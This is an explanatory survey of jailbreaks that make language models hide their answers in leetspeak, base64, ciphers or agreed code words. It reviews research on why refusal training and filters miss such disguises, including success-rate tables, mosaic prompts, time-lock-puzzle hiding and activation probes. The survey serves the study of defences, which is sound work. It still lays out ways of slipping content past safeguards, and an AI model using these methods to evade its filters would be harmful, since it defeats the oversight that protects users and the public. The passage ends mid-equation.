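# Jailbreaks that make a language model answer in leetspeak or another disguise, and the filters that miss them

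## Leetspeak answers and the places a safeguard can look

A large language model is a program that continues text, answering a question piece by piece. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with making weapons, and often run separate filters on what users type and what the model writes back. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks disguise the answer. The user asks for the forbidden material in odd spelling, in a code, or with harmless words replacing the ones that would reveal the subject, and a filter that checks only the finished text may let it through.

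Output obfuscation means getting a model to disguise its answer so that a filter does not recognise the content, though the literature has no settled name for the wider family it belongs to. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) classes leetspeak and base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, as "orthographic techniques". *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) has a family called "Encoding & Obfuscation" and lists "character-level encoding" among the labels that other authors prefer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "output obfuscation attacks". "Latent-encoding attack" is not a standard name, and it is a little misleading because "latent" in machine learning usually refers to a model's internal numbers,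 while the disguise here is in the visible text.

Leetspeak is spelling in which similar-looking digits or symbols replace letters, as in "h3ll0". It developed on computer bulletin boards in the 1980s, and one theory is that users invented it to get banned words past the operators' text filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the gaming platform, records a user typing "n@me" after the filter had blanked out a message. It also notes that leetspeak ranges from forms anybody can read, such as "h4cker", to dense strings of symbols, and that it works because people recognise shapes while a simple filter compares characters. *Breaking the boundaries*, a paper on how readers recognise printed words, cites an experiment in which volunteers responded faster to MATERIAL after a glimpse of M4T3R14L.

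### One sentence in three forms

Take an instruction that no real filter would mind:

- Plain English: Put the bread in the oven at noon.
- Leetspeak: Pu7 th3 br34d in th3 0v3n 47 n00n.
- Agreed code words: Put the letter in the drawer at sunset.

Leetspeak is a self-contained disguise, because any person or program that knows it can decode an answer from its text alone. Base64 is also self-contained, though hardly anyone can read it at sight.

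The code-word version is a context-dependent disguise. Its real meaning is available only to a reader who also has the question, where the user laid down that "letter" stands for bread, "drawer" for oven and "sunset" for noon. Without that key, no amount of cleverness will find the baking in it, because taken by itself the sentence really is an ordinary instruction about a letter. (In longer answers the line blurs. A page of advice about leaving letters in a drawer at 220 degrees until they turn golden would make most readers suspicious.)

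A jailbreak can disguise either the question or the answer. A user may write the question in leetspeak and get a reply in plain English, which hides the request from a check on the prompt but leaves the reply readable to a check on the output. Or the user may ask in plain text and get a disguised answer. Much of the literature on encoded text concerns disguised questions, so its results do not automatically apply to disguised answers.

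### What odd spelling does inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A component called a tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own token, while rare strings are split into several short ones. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes two, "you" and "neg".

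Disguised text therefore tends to break into more and shorter pieces. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran a 613-character passage through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and got 128 tokens. They then applied a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the passage, still 613 characters long, took 294 tokens. Their proposed filter computes the average number of characters per token and flags text where it is low. On about 120,000 prompts, some plain and the rest in one of five disguises including leetspeak, it told the two groups apart with more than 99% accuracy. The check is useful and takes little compute, but it only detects how the text is written. It would probably flag the leetspeak sentence about bread, although that sentence is harmless, and would likely let the code-word sentence through because it consists of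 ordinary English words.

For each token the model then computes, layer after layer, a list of numbers called activations. Llama 2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 such numbers per token at each of them. Treat the list as coordinates and every token becomes a point in what researchers call representation space, where texts can be nearer or farther apart. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. (How a text's style and its harmfulness lie in that space is a question that researchers took up in 2024 and 2025.)

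Altered spelling changes the tokens a model reads, but its later activations can still be much the same as for the normal spelling. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that Llama 2-7B normally reads as one token into two, for instance "table" into "ta" and "ble", and compared the activations near the end of the network with those for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", cut into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", cut into "err" and "or". In the fifth of cases with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token matched the one it gave for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When "advanced" was cut after "ad", the model predicted words like "technology", as it does for the whole word, but when the cut came before the final "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d"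 had begun a new word.

Typos also split a word into several tokens, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the original word could often still be read from the model's middle layers, most reliably around layer 15.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters. At each position, they found the five vocabulary entries that the activations most resembled, then counted how many of the original tokens appeared among these entries anywhere in the passage. At the best layer, the share ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the test. To check whether the models used these recovered words, they subtracted the matching component from the activations. Accuracy fell substantially when they started subtracting in the early layers but hardly fell when they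 started in the late layers, presumably because the model had already used the words by then.

A model's capability cost is the accuracy it loses when it must work under a jailbreak or in a disguised form. These experiments suggest it can vary widely. On a set of easy school science questions, Google's Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 percentage points when it received the input character by character, while Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. The recovery score alone does not explain the difference, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B recovered fewer words than the Llama model but lost only 2.3 points.

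None of those tests used actual leetspeak, which replaces letters with other characters rather than just splitting words in new places. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) comes closer. One of its tasks asks models to restore text with leetspeak-style substitutions to plain English, and counts an answer as right only if it matches the original exactly. GPT-5 got 91% right, GPT-4 79%, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) 0%. Exact matching can understate how well a model reads the text. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12%, but its answers were on average 94% similar to the originals, character for character, so for most purposes it could read the text. Real ciphers were harder. GPT-5 got 40% exactly right on Morse code and Caesar ciphers, with encoding and decoding counted together.

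Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, an Italian model. Of the seven families of technique, encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate, at 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%). A model of that size may have failed to decode the disguised text, though the study did not test this. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about larger models, which can decode such text.

A strong model is hard to defend with a weaker filter, because the model can write in a form that the filter cannot read. Cost encourages developers to use weaker filters. In an earlier Anthropic set-up that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the model checking the answers was even smaller than the compact model checking the questions.

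### Following one request through the system

Suppose a service must not give baking advice. A user asks in plain English when to put the bread in the oven and requests the answer in leetspeak. Five kinds of safeguard could catch this, and they differ mainly in the information available to them.

| Safeguard | What it works from | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, as the model itself processes it | When the model replies |
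| Input classifier | The user's prompt | Before the answer starts |
| Output-only classifier | The answer, without the prompt | During or after the answer |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the answer together | From the prompt onwards |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers | At any token |

The input classifier, a separate model that judges the prompt, is the first safeguard that can catch the request. It should do so easily here, since the user asks about bread explicitly. If the user had also written the question in leetspeak, catching it would depend on whether the classifier had learned to read leetspeak.

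If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse it. Refusal training is the only one of the five safeguards that adds no separate checker, because developers train the model itself to turn down harmful requests. It can fail even when the model understands every word, since the training examples may not have covered disguised spellings. Researchers call this failure mismatched generalisation.

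The output-only classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built one in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the earlier set-up. Their classifier produces a new score at every token and cuts the answer off as soon as the score passes a limit. It can learn to recognise "br34d", but not that "letter" means bread, because in the next conversation "letter" may mean a bicycle, or a letter. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. The defence against these codes therefore relies heavily on a judgement made before any answer exists.

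An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt, so it sees the instructions for the disguise as well as the disguised text. The version that Cunningham and colleagues built first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them. The classifier may still fail to decode a long answer correctly, and Cunningham and colleagues claim only that effective disguises become harder to find.

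An activation probe does without the text altogether. In its simplest form it is a linear probe: a weighted sum of activations trained to detect one property, such as harmful content. Write *a* for the list of activations at some token, *w* for a list of weights of the same length and *b* for a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results together with *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

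*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

A safeguard that checks the model's activations might catch disguised answers that a text filter misses. To write "letter" wherever it means "bread", the model presumably has to keep track of bread somewhere, and some trace of that may remain in the activations even though the word never appears in the answer. Only experiments can show whether the trace is there and whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect it.

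### Attack success and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grading rule. Sharma and colleagues took attempts from a programme that paid people to break their system, and counted a success when the answer held at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 14% of attempts succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. But even a model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer only about 16% of the time, probably because the participants had reworded their questions so much that the answers no longer served the original purpose. In another test in the same paper, the researchers used machine-generated attempts, discarded those that failed on an unguarded model, and applied a different grading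 rule. This time, 86% of attempts succeeded against refusal training alone. Comparing success rates between papers is mostly a mistake, because they depend heavily on the choice of attempts and the grading rule.

An average can also hide a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. Defenders worry most about this kind of jailbreak, and a system with a very low attack success rate could still have one that nobody has found.

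The refusal rate is the share of traffic that a safeguard blocks, and on ordinary traffic those blocks are mostly false alarms. A classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold reduces the attack success rate but raises the refusal rate, because it stops more harmless conversations along with more jailbreaks. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero and a refusal rate of 100%. Most people who write "n00b" are joking with friends, and a rule against odd spelling would block them along with the jailbreaks that use leetspeak.

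Sharma and colleagues' first prototype strongly favoured safety and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Any given classifier has to trade safety against refusals, but a better classifier can improve both. When the researchers applied the later method to the prototype's original subject matter, the resulting classifier refused about 1.74% of traffic and had a lower attack success rate than the prototype, although nobody had yet attacked that version directly.

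A fair comparison requires holding one of the two rates fixed. Cunningham and colleagues set each of their probes and classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then count how many jailbreaks get past.

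## Before 2025: safeguards that did not cover unusual spellings

Network security had a similar problem in the 1990s. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, and most of them looked for strings of characters that suggested one. But the same string can have several spellings. In a web address, "%65" is another way of writing the letter "e", so a server decodes "br%65ad" as "bread". A detector that searches only for "bread" misses the encoded spelling.

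Engineers can repair that gap by teaching the detector the server's decoding rules, and they mostly have for the basic tricks. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described a harder problem. A detector that only copies passing traffic has to predict what the receiving machine will do with each packet of data, and the packet often does not contain enough information for that. For example, one machine may discard a damaged packet that another accepts. An attacker who knows this can make the detector and the target reconstruct different messages. Ptacek and Newsham tested their attacks on four of the most popular detectors of the day, and all four were vulnerable to every attack.

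Both problems recur with language models. A filter that misses leetspeak lacks an ability it could have, like the detector that could not decode "%65". Missing an agreed code word is closer to the case of the damaged packet, because the text alone does not determine how the recipient will interpret it.

### Why refusals did not carry over

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as two explanations for why jailbreaks still worked on models that had gone through extensive safety training.

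Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak can set them against each other by adding an innocent-looking instruction about the form of the answer to a forbidden request. The instruction is chosen so that a refusal would break it, and its exact wording matters. With one such instruction, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of harmful requests, compared with 6% when the researchers replaced the key phrase with a neutral one.

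Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers a narrower range of text than the model's initial training. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, which includes some base64, Morse code and leetspeak because people have posted them online. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, probably almost all in ordinary language. The model can therefore learn to follow instructions written in these other forms without learning to refuse the harmful ones.

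Wei and colleagues thought that larger models would solve neither problem. They traced competing objectives to the training method. OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT, which they say GPT-4 is based on, rewarded preferred answers but also penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour, so even safety training involved a trade-off. Mismatched generalisation looks easier to fix because developers can add safety examples in the missing forms, but a larger model learns to read more forms, and developers have to add examples to cover them all.

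### The experiments of 2023

The researchers tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced in March 2023, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 from April of that year, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of how often any of these disguises works today.

The researchers started with 32 harmful requests. Sixteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and they adapted the other sixteen from a collection of attempts to provoke an Anthropic model. These were hard targets, because the developers had used such examples to guide safety training. The researchers ran each request through 30 methods, including a control that left it unchanged, and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as those where the model had failed to understand the request.

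| What the method changed | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 unclear | Claude v1.3 answered | Claude v1.3 unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13 | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Base64 question, ordinary answer | 9% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Ordinary question, base64 answer | 6% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
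| Base64 question and answer | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| A rule about the answer's writing style | 22% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Leetspeak rarely worked, with GPT-4 answering three of the 32 requests (9%), compared with one in the control, and Claude answering none. GPT-4 refused 84% of the leetspeak requests and gave unclear responses to only 6%, so it could apparently read them. Refusal training may have carried over because leetspeak is close to normal spelling. ROT13 mostly failed because the models could not follow it. Mismatched generalisation should weaken safeguards most with Base64, which is further from ordinary writing than leetspeak but was still readable to the models.

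When the question was in plain English and only the answer was to be in base64, GPT-4 complied twice in 32 attempts and Claude once, hardly more than with no disguise. The models could read the question, and they usually refused it. Asking for a base64 answer made a much bigger difference when the question was in base64 too. GPT-4 then complied 11 times, compared with 3 times when only the question was encoded. Wei and colleagues inferred that what a model has already written affects whether it then refuses. Presumably a few lines of base64 are a weaker cue to stop than a few lines of plain English.

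These numbers come from a small sample, and the grading checked only whether an answer was on topic. It did not measure how much the jailbreak reduced the model's capability, so an answer full of mistakes could count as a success. The experiments measured refusals by the models themselves, with no separate filter reading the answers.

Wei and colleagues' claim about filters is therefore a good argument, not a finding. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter may be unable to decode what the model can. In their own tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the requests in which both the prompt and the reply were meant to be in base64, while GPT-4 had little trouble with them. A filter with the abilities of GPT-3.5 would probably have been useless against GPT-4 writing in base64.

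They expected the problem to grow and suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13 reliably. They seem to have been partly right about GPT-5, which had mixed results on ciphers in tests by Hou and colleagues.

Training against particular jailbreaks did not solve the problem either. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role-play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless control question framed the same way. Other methods still got past its safeguards. Combining methods worked far better than using any disguise alone, with top success rates of 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each model. The researchers also tested 317 requests they had not looked at while designing their methods. At least one of the three strongest methods succeeded for 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with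 Claude.

The two explanations fit these results, but Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data and acknowledged that they had confirmed the explanations only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the explanations as "a prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

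### If a model can write in any code

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether a filter could ever be complete. They describe a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a set *P* of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter decides whether a text belongs to *P* by checking for patterns, for example words on a list. A semantic filter decides by the text's meaning, and their main results are about semantic filters.

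Glukhov and colleagues base one of their arguments on Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. The researchers concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It also has little to do with disguised prose, because swapping letters for digits does not make a text undecidable.

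Their other argument is about disguises directly, and it holds for texts of limited length. Let *g* be any reversible rewriting, one that turns every text into a different text so that somebody who knows the reverse rule, *g*⁻¹, can recover the original. A substitution cipher is an example. The argument then needs three premises:

1. If a text *x* is forbidden, *g*(*x*) is forbidden too, provided the recipient knows *g*⁻¹, because the recipient gets the same content.
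2. The model can carry out any rewriting *g* that a user describes.
3. The filter reads only the answer and does not know which rewriting, if any, the user has in mind.

Suppose that the filter permits at least one text and forbids at least one other. Take a permitted text, say "Put the letter in the drawer at sunset", and a forbidden one, "Put the bread in the oven at noon". There is a reversible rewriting that simply swaps these two sentences and leaves everything else alone. The user may have asked for it. So the sentence about the letter may be the sentence about the bread in disguise, and the filter has to forbid it. But the same reasoning works for every other permitted text, which leaves nothing that the filter can permit. The only consistent alternative is to forbid nothing. In symbols, *P* is either the empty set or the set of all texts. (Glukhov and colleagues swap whole groups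 of texts of equal size, but a single pair is enough to see the idea.)

The researchers acknowledged that the second premise was doubtful in 2023, because models made mistakes even in arithmetic, but they expected access to tools for running code to help. Work from 2023 and 2024 found that strong models could hold conversations in ciphers. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Position* (2024), cites GPT-4's ability to encrypt its answers as a sign of what was coming.

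The proof is logically sound, but it depends heavily on the word "may", which requires the filter to forbid a sentence whenever any user might be reading it in code. Real filters estimate how likely that is and accept some errors in both directions. Nearly everyone who receives a sentence about a letter in a drawer wants to know about a letter, so a filter that allows the sentence will usually be right. The proof rules out a filter that uses only the answer and never makes a mistake, which is a much stricter standard than anyone sets for a working safeguard.

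Many of the rewritings in the proof would also be useless to an attacker. To ask for the swap above, the user has to write out the sentence about bread, and so must already have the forbidden information. A useful code is a short rule that works on text the user has never seen. ROT13 is such a rule, but its output doesn't look like normal writing, and a filter can detect that. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would generally have to rely on all-purpose rules, because attackers do not know in advance what the model will say or what the filter permits. Code words made of ordinary English are harder for the filter to detect, but the user has to guess beforehand which words will need replacing.

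The third premise is the weakest. A model can use a code only if it learned the code in training or the user explains it. If the code is common knowledge, as leetspeak is, the filter can recognize it too. If the user explains it in the conversation, an exchange classifier can read the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result does not cover filters that consider both inputs and outputs.

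Their broader argument is that a user can ask for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, which they call a mosaic prompt. Even if the filter permits only two replies, the user can treat one as 0 and the other as 1 and ask for the forbidden answer one binary digit at a time, in a new conversation each time. The bread sentence has 33 characters, counting spaces, so at eight digits per character this would take 264 conversations. Only a filter that permits a single reply would be completely safe from this, and it would make the chatbot useless. But the scheme also needs a model that can work out, say, the 143rd digit of an answer without writing the answer down, and input checks that allow all 264 requests.

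### Hiding a request behind slow arithmetic

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion. Their main result requires only that the filter have much less computing time than the model. The user and model do not need to share a code that the filter lacks.

The main ingredient is a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. Its best-known version, from 1996, starts with two large prime numbers *p* and *q* and their product *n*. The setter picks a number *r* and publishes *r* and *n*. The solution is

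*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who knows only *n* has to square *r*, take the remainder, square the result, and so on, *t* times in a row. As far as cryptographers know, extra computers do not speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. The setter knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut by first computing *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and then *r*^*e* mod *n*.

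This can be checked by hand with small numbers. Let *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, so that *n* = 33. The slow way goes from 2 to 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The shortcut gives *e* = 32 mod 20 = 12, and 2^12 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves nothing here, but if *t* is a billion, the slow way takes a billion steps, while the setter still needs only about as many steps as *n* has binary digits.

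Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks ordinary. They encrypt the request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then process the puzzle and ciphertext so that together they look like random digits. A program that generates text normally uses random digits to choose among possible next words. When it uses these digits instead, it produces a prompt with the same statistical properties as an innocent one. A specially designed model can recover the digits from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not run long enough to solve the puzzle, and it cannot detect that the prompt contains one.

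This is a theorem, assuming that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, but it shows only that some model exists for which every possible filter of that kind fails. No company sells a chatbot that searches its prompts for time-lock puzzles, and Ball and colleagues admit in their 2025 paper that the model's behaviour may seem contrived. They reply that an outside filter is supposed to work whatever model is behind it. They also point out that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have turned out to matter. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had looked like a theoretical oddity. The warning is fair, but it is not evidence that existing chatbots have this weakness.

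They prove a second theorem, about output filters that receive both the prompt and the answer and may even run for longer than the model. It therefore covers exchange classifiers, which the strict result of Glukhov and colleagues does not. The theorem relies on an unusual notion of harm. The model hides a puzzle in an innocent-looking answer, and the answer counts as harmful because somebody with much more time than the filter can solve the puzzle. They acknowledge in the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful.

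Quanta Magazine wrote in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that systems like this "can never be completely safe". That summary is reasonable if the emphasis is on "completely", because the theorems don't estimate how many holes an actual filter has or how hard they are to find.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. The first requirement resembles the parity that Wei and colleagues asked for, but Wei and colleagues worried that a filter would lack the ability to decode, while Ball and colleagues worried that it would lack the time. Glukhov and colleagues disagree with Ball and colleagues about internals. They wrote in 2024 that a model's internal representations could at best be proxies for the content of a text, with their own errors and weaknesses, and left them out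 of their analysis. Neither of these two groups proved anything about how well an activation probe would perform.

### Why leetspeak is an easier case

Leetspeak does not meet the conditions of these proofs. Its substitution rule is publicly known, and decoding takes so little computation that even a fast filter can do it. A "1" can stand for "i" or "l", but the rest of the word nearly always shows which is meant. A filter that lets "br34d" through has a gap in its training, of the kind that engineers closed in their network detectors. A filter that misses base64 has the same kind of gap, since any computer can decode base64 exactly.

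The proofs are more relevant to the full set of possible codes. A developer can train a filter on leetspeak, base64, Morse and a hundred others, and a user can still invent a new one or apply two in succession. To stop codes that the filter cannot read, the developer might block any text that looks encoded, perhaps with a check like Zychlinski and Kainan's, which counts characters per token. But programmers have good reasons to paste base64 into chatbots, and blocking them raises the refusal rate.

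Closing off the common codes is still worthwhile, because attackers who can no longer use leetspeak have to move to something less familiar, which the model itself may handle badly, as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 did with ROT13. In early 2025, Anthropic reported on classifiers it had trained partly on disguised text, and researchers could begin to measure how much protection closing off these codes gives in practice.

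## 2024 to 2025: what activations show about style and harm

Wei and colleagues had to explain the failures of GPT-4 and Claude without seeing the models' activations, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had access to them. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama and read its activations, and in 2024 and 2025 researchers did so with thousands of jailbreak prompts. They wanted to know what a jailbreak changes inside the model and whether the activations still mark the request as harmful.

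### The near-neighbour hypothesis

One explanation of why disguises work has no standard name, but "near-neighbour hypothesis" describes it fairly well. Take a harmful text and rewrite it in another style, say leetspeak, without altering its meaning. The hypothesis makes two claims about what happens:

1. The activations hardly move in the directions of representation space that carry meaning, so the model still has the harmful content to work with.
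2. They move far enough in other directions to leave the region where the model refuses or a filter responds.

(A separate filter computes its own activations, so for a filter both claims concern the filter's representation space, which may differ a lot from the model's.)

An example with invented numbers shows how both claims can be true. Each text has two coordinates, one for harm and one for how far its style is from ordinary writing. A detector computes a weighted sum of the two and responds if that sum is at least 1.

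| Text (invented) | (harm, style) | Score with weights (1, −0.6) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain English | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The same request in leetspeak | (2, 3) | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 2.0 |
| A harmless joke in leetspeak | (0, 3) | −1.8 | 0.0 |

With weights (1, −0.6), the detector catches the plain request but misses the equally harmful leetspeak one. In the linear probe formula, the threshold of 1 corresponds to *b* = −1, and the probabilities are 73% for the plain request and 31% for the leetspeak one.

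A detector could easily learn that negative weight if most of the leetspeak in its training data was banter between friends, because odd spelling would then be a sign that a text was harmless. After developers add harmful requests in leetspeak, that sign is no longer reliable, and training can settle on weights like (1, 0), which flag both requests but not the joke. If the training data had contained no odd spelling, every example would have had a style of 0, and any style weight would have fitted the data equally well.

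The repair works only because the leetspeak request still has a harm of 2. If the model could not read half the words, the request might end up at (0.5, 3), and the weights (1, 0) would miss it too. The model might also answer a request at (2, 3), where the harm is easy to detect, because refusing depends on something else. These cases can look the same in the model's output, so researchers have to look at the activations to distinguish them. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and none is labelled "harm" or "style".

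### How much meaning survives odd spelling

Small models lose much of the meaning of misspelled words. *From Tokens to Words* describes a test in which researchers swapped two neighbouring letters of a word, deleted a letter or added one, then checked which word in Llama 2-7B's vocabulary the activations at the end of the misspelled word most resembled. At the best layer, this was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, compared with more than 80% for words that they had only split in unusual places. Leetspeak often changes two or three characters in a word, so a model of this size would probably do worse on it.

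Technical terms may be harder still. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token. They note that this excludes rare words, technical terms and names, for which reassembling a word from its pieces probably matters most. Many words that a safeguard needs to detect, such as chemical names, fall into these groups.

The loss also appears in whole conversations. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) sent 300 harmful requests to five open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, each in plain text and in six altered forms, one of which was leetspeak with some emoji. The grading included a category for replies that showed the model had misunderstood, whereas most gradings only separate refusals from answers. In plain text, the models gave harmful help 22.87% of the time and almost never misunderstood.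 In leetspeak, harmful help fell to 2.40% and misunderstandings rose to 36.47%. For example, one model took a leetspeak spelling of "step-by-step" as a request for an image measuring 573 by 573 pixels.

Maddula also followed the 343 cases in which a model had given harmful help in plain text. When the same request arrived in leetspeak, the model misunderstood it in 242 cases, handled it safely in 67, and still gave harmful help in 26, while the other 8 were unclear. A grader who counted only harmful answers would have concluded that leetspeak made the models safer. These counts are a little uncertain because an automated judge assigned most of the labels and called replies misunderstandings more readily than the human checker did. Most of the harmful help came from a single model, Mistral 7B.

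Small models have more trouble reading codes that are further from normal spelling. None of the open models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B could not decode base64 either. If a model cannot read the disguised text, the first claim of the hypothesis is false for that model, and what it does next is little evidence for or against the second claim.

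### Where jailbreaks end up

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) examined leetspeak directly, though in a weak model. The researchers combined 352 harmful requests with 24 types of jailbreak and tested them on Vicuna 13B v1.5, an open chatbot with a reputation for being easy to jailbreak. Eighteen of the types came from Wei and colleagues, but the researchers left out base64 and ROT13.

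They needed a direction in representation space that stood for harm. To get one, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one in nearly the same words, and averaged the difference between the activations of the two versions:

*v* = average of (*a*(harmful question) − *a*(harmless question))

The cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and *v* is then a rough measure of harm. It was 0.55 for harmful requests without a jailbreak and much lower for most of the successful jailbreaks, as expected from the second claim if *v* points towards the region where the model refuses.

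For leetspeak the similarity was negative, yet leetspeak succeeded in only 19% of attempts, compared with 97% for the most effective jailbreak. A low reading of harm therefore does not seem to be enough to get an answer. The researchers suspect that Vicuna often did not understand the prompt, as they saw in some examples. In the terms of the invented example, the request probably lost much of its harm coordinate because the model could not read it.

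Two other jailbreaks are more relevant to disguised answers, because they left the request in ordinary English and only prescribed a format for the reply. They succeeded 67% and 26% of the time, even though the harm reading from the model's activations stayed high in some examples. The researchers suggest this could be due to mismatched generalisation or competing objectives, the two explanations that Wei and colleagues had proposed.

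Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky also asked whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. For each type, they computed the average change in activations that the jailbreak causes, then subtracted this change while the model answered prompts that used other types. All the test prompts had previously succeeded, but subtracting the change computed for one type cut the success rate to zero for eleven of the twelve types they tested, including its own, and to 5% for the other.

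The researchers took this as preliminary evidence for a shared mechanism, but part of the effect may come from how they built the vectors. Each vector is a jailbroken request minus the plain request, so subtracting it adds back some of the plain request, which the model refuses. Translating requests into Italian almost never worked as a jailbreak, yet subtracting the Italian vector reduced the success of all twelve jailbreak types more than subtracting a random vector did.

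### The safety boundary

By 2025, published accounts disagreed about which layers a jailbreak affects and whether it acts gradually or suddenly. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) blamed small samples, since many earlier studies had used only about 100 prompts. They collected 32,507 prompts, some harmless, some harmful and some carrying one of seven kinds of jailbreak, and ran them through Vicuna-7B-v1.3. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and mapped them with a method that tries to preserve the distances between points.

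On these maps, harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks mostly landed outside it. The shift was largest in the early and middle layers. Gao and colleagues call the edge of the cluster the safety boundary, and looked for it by pushing the activations of harmful prompts in random directions:

*a* ← *a* + *r*·*û*

Here *û* is a random direction of length 1 and *r* is the size of the push. With *r* at 0, the defence held in more than 99% of cases. As *r* grew, this figure fell slowly at first, then sharply within a narrow range of *r* (between 10 and 20 in the lowest layer). The steepest point of the fall serves as an estimate of the distance to the boundary, and this estimate increases with depth.

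They then tried to force jailbreaks back inside. Their defence replaces an activation *x* with

*x*′ = *α*·tanh(*β*(*x* − *μ*)) + *μ*

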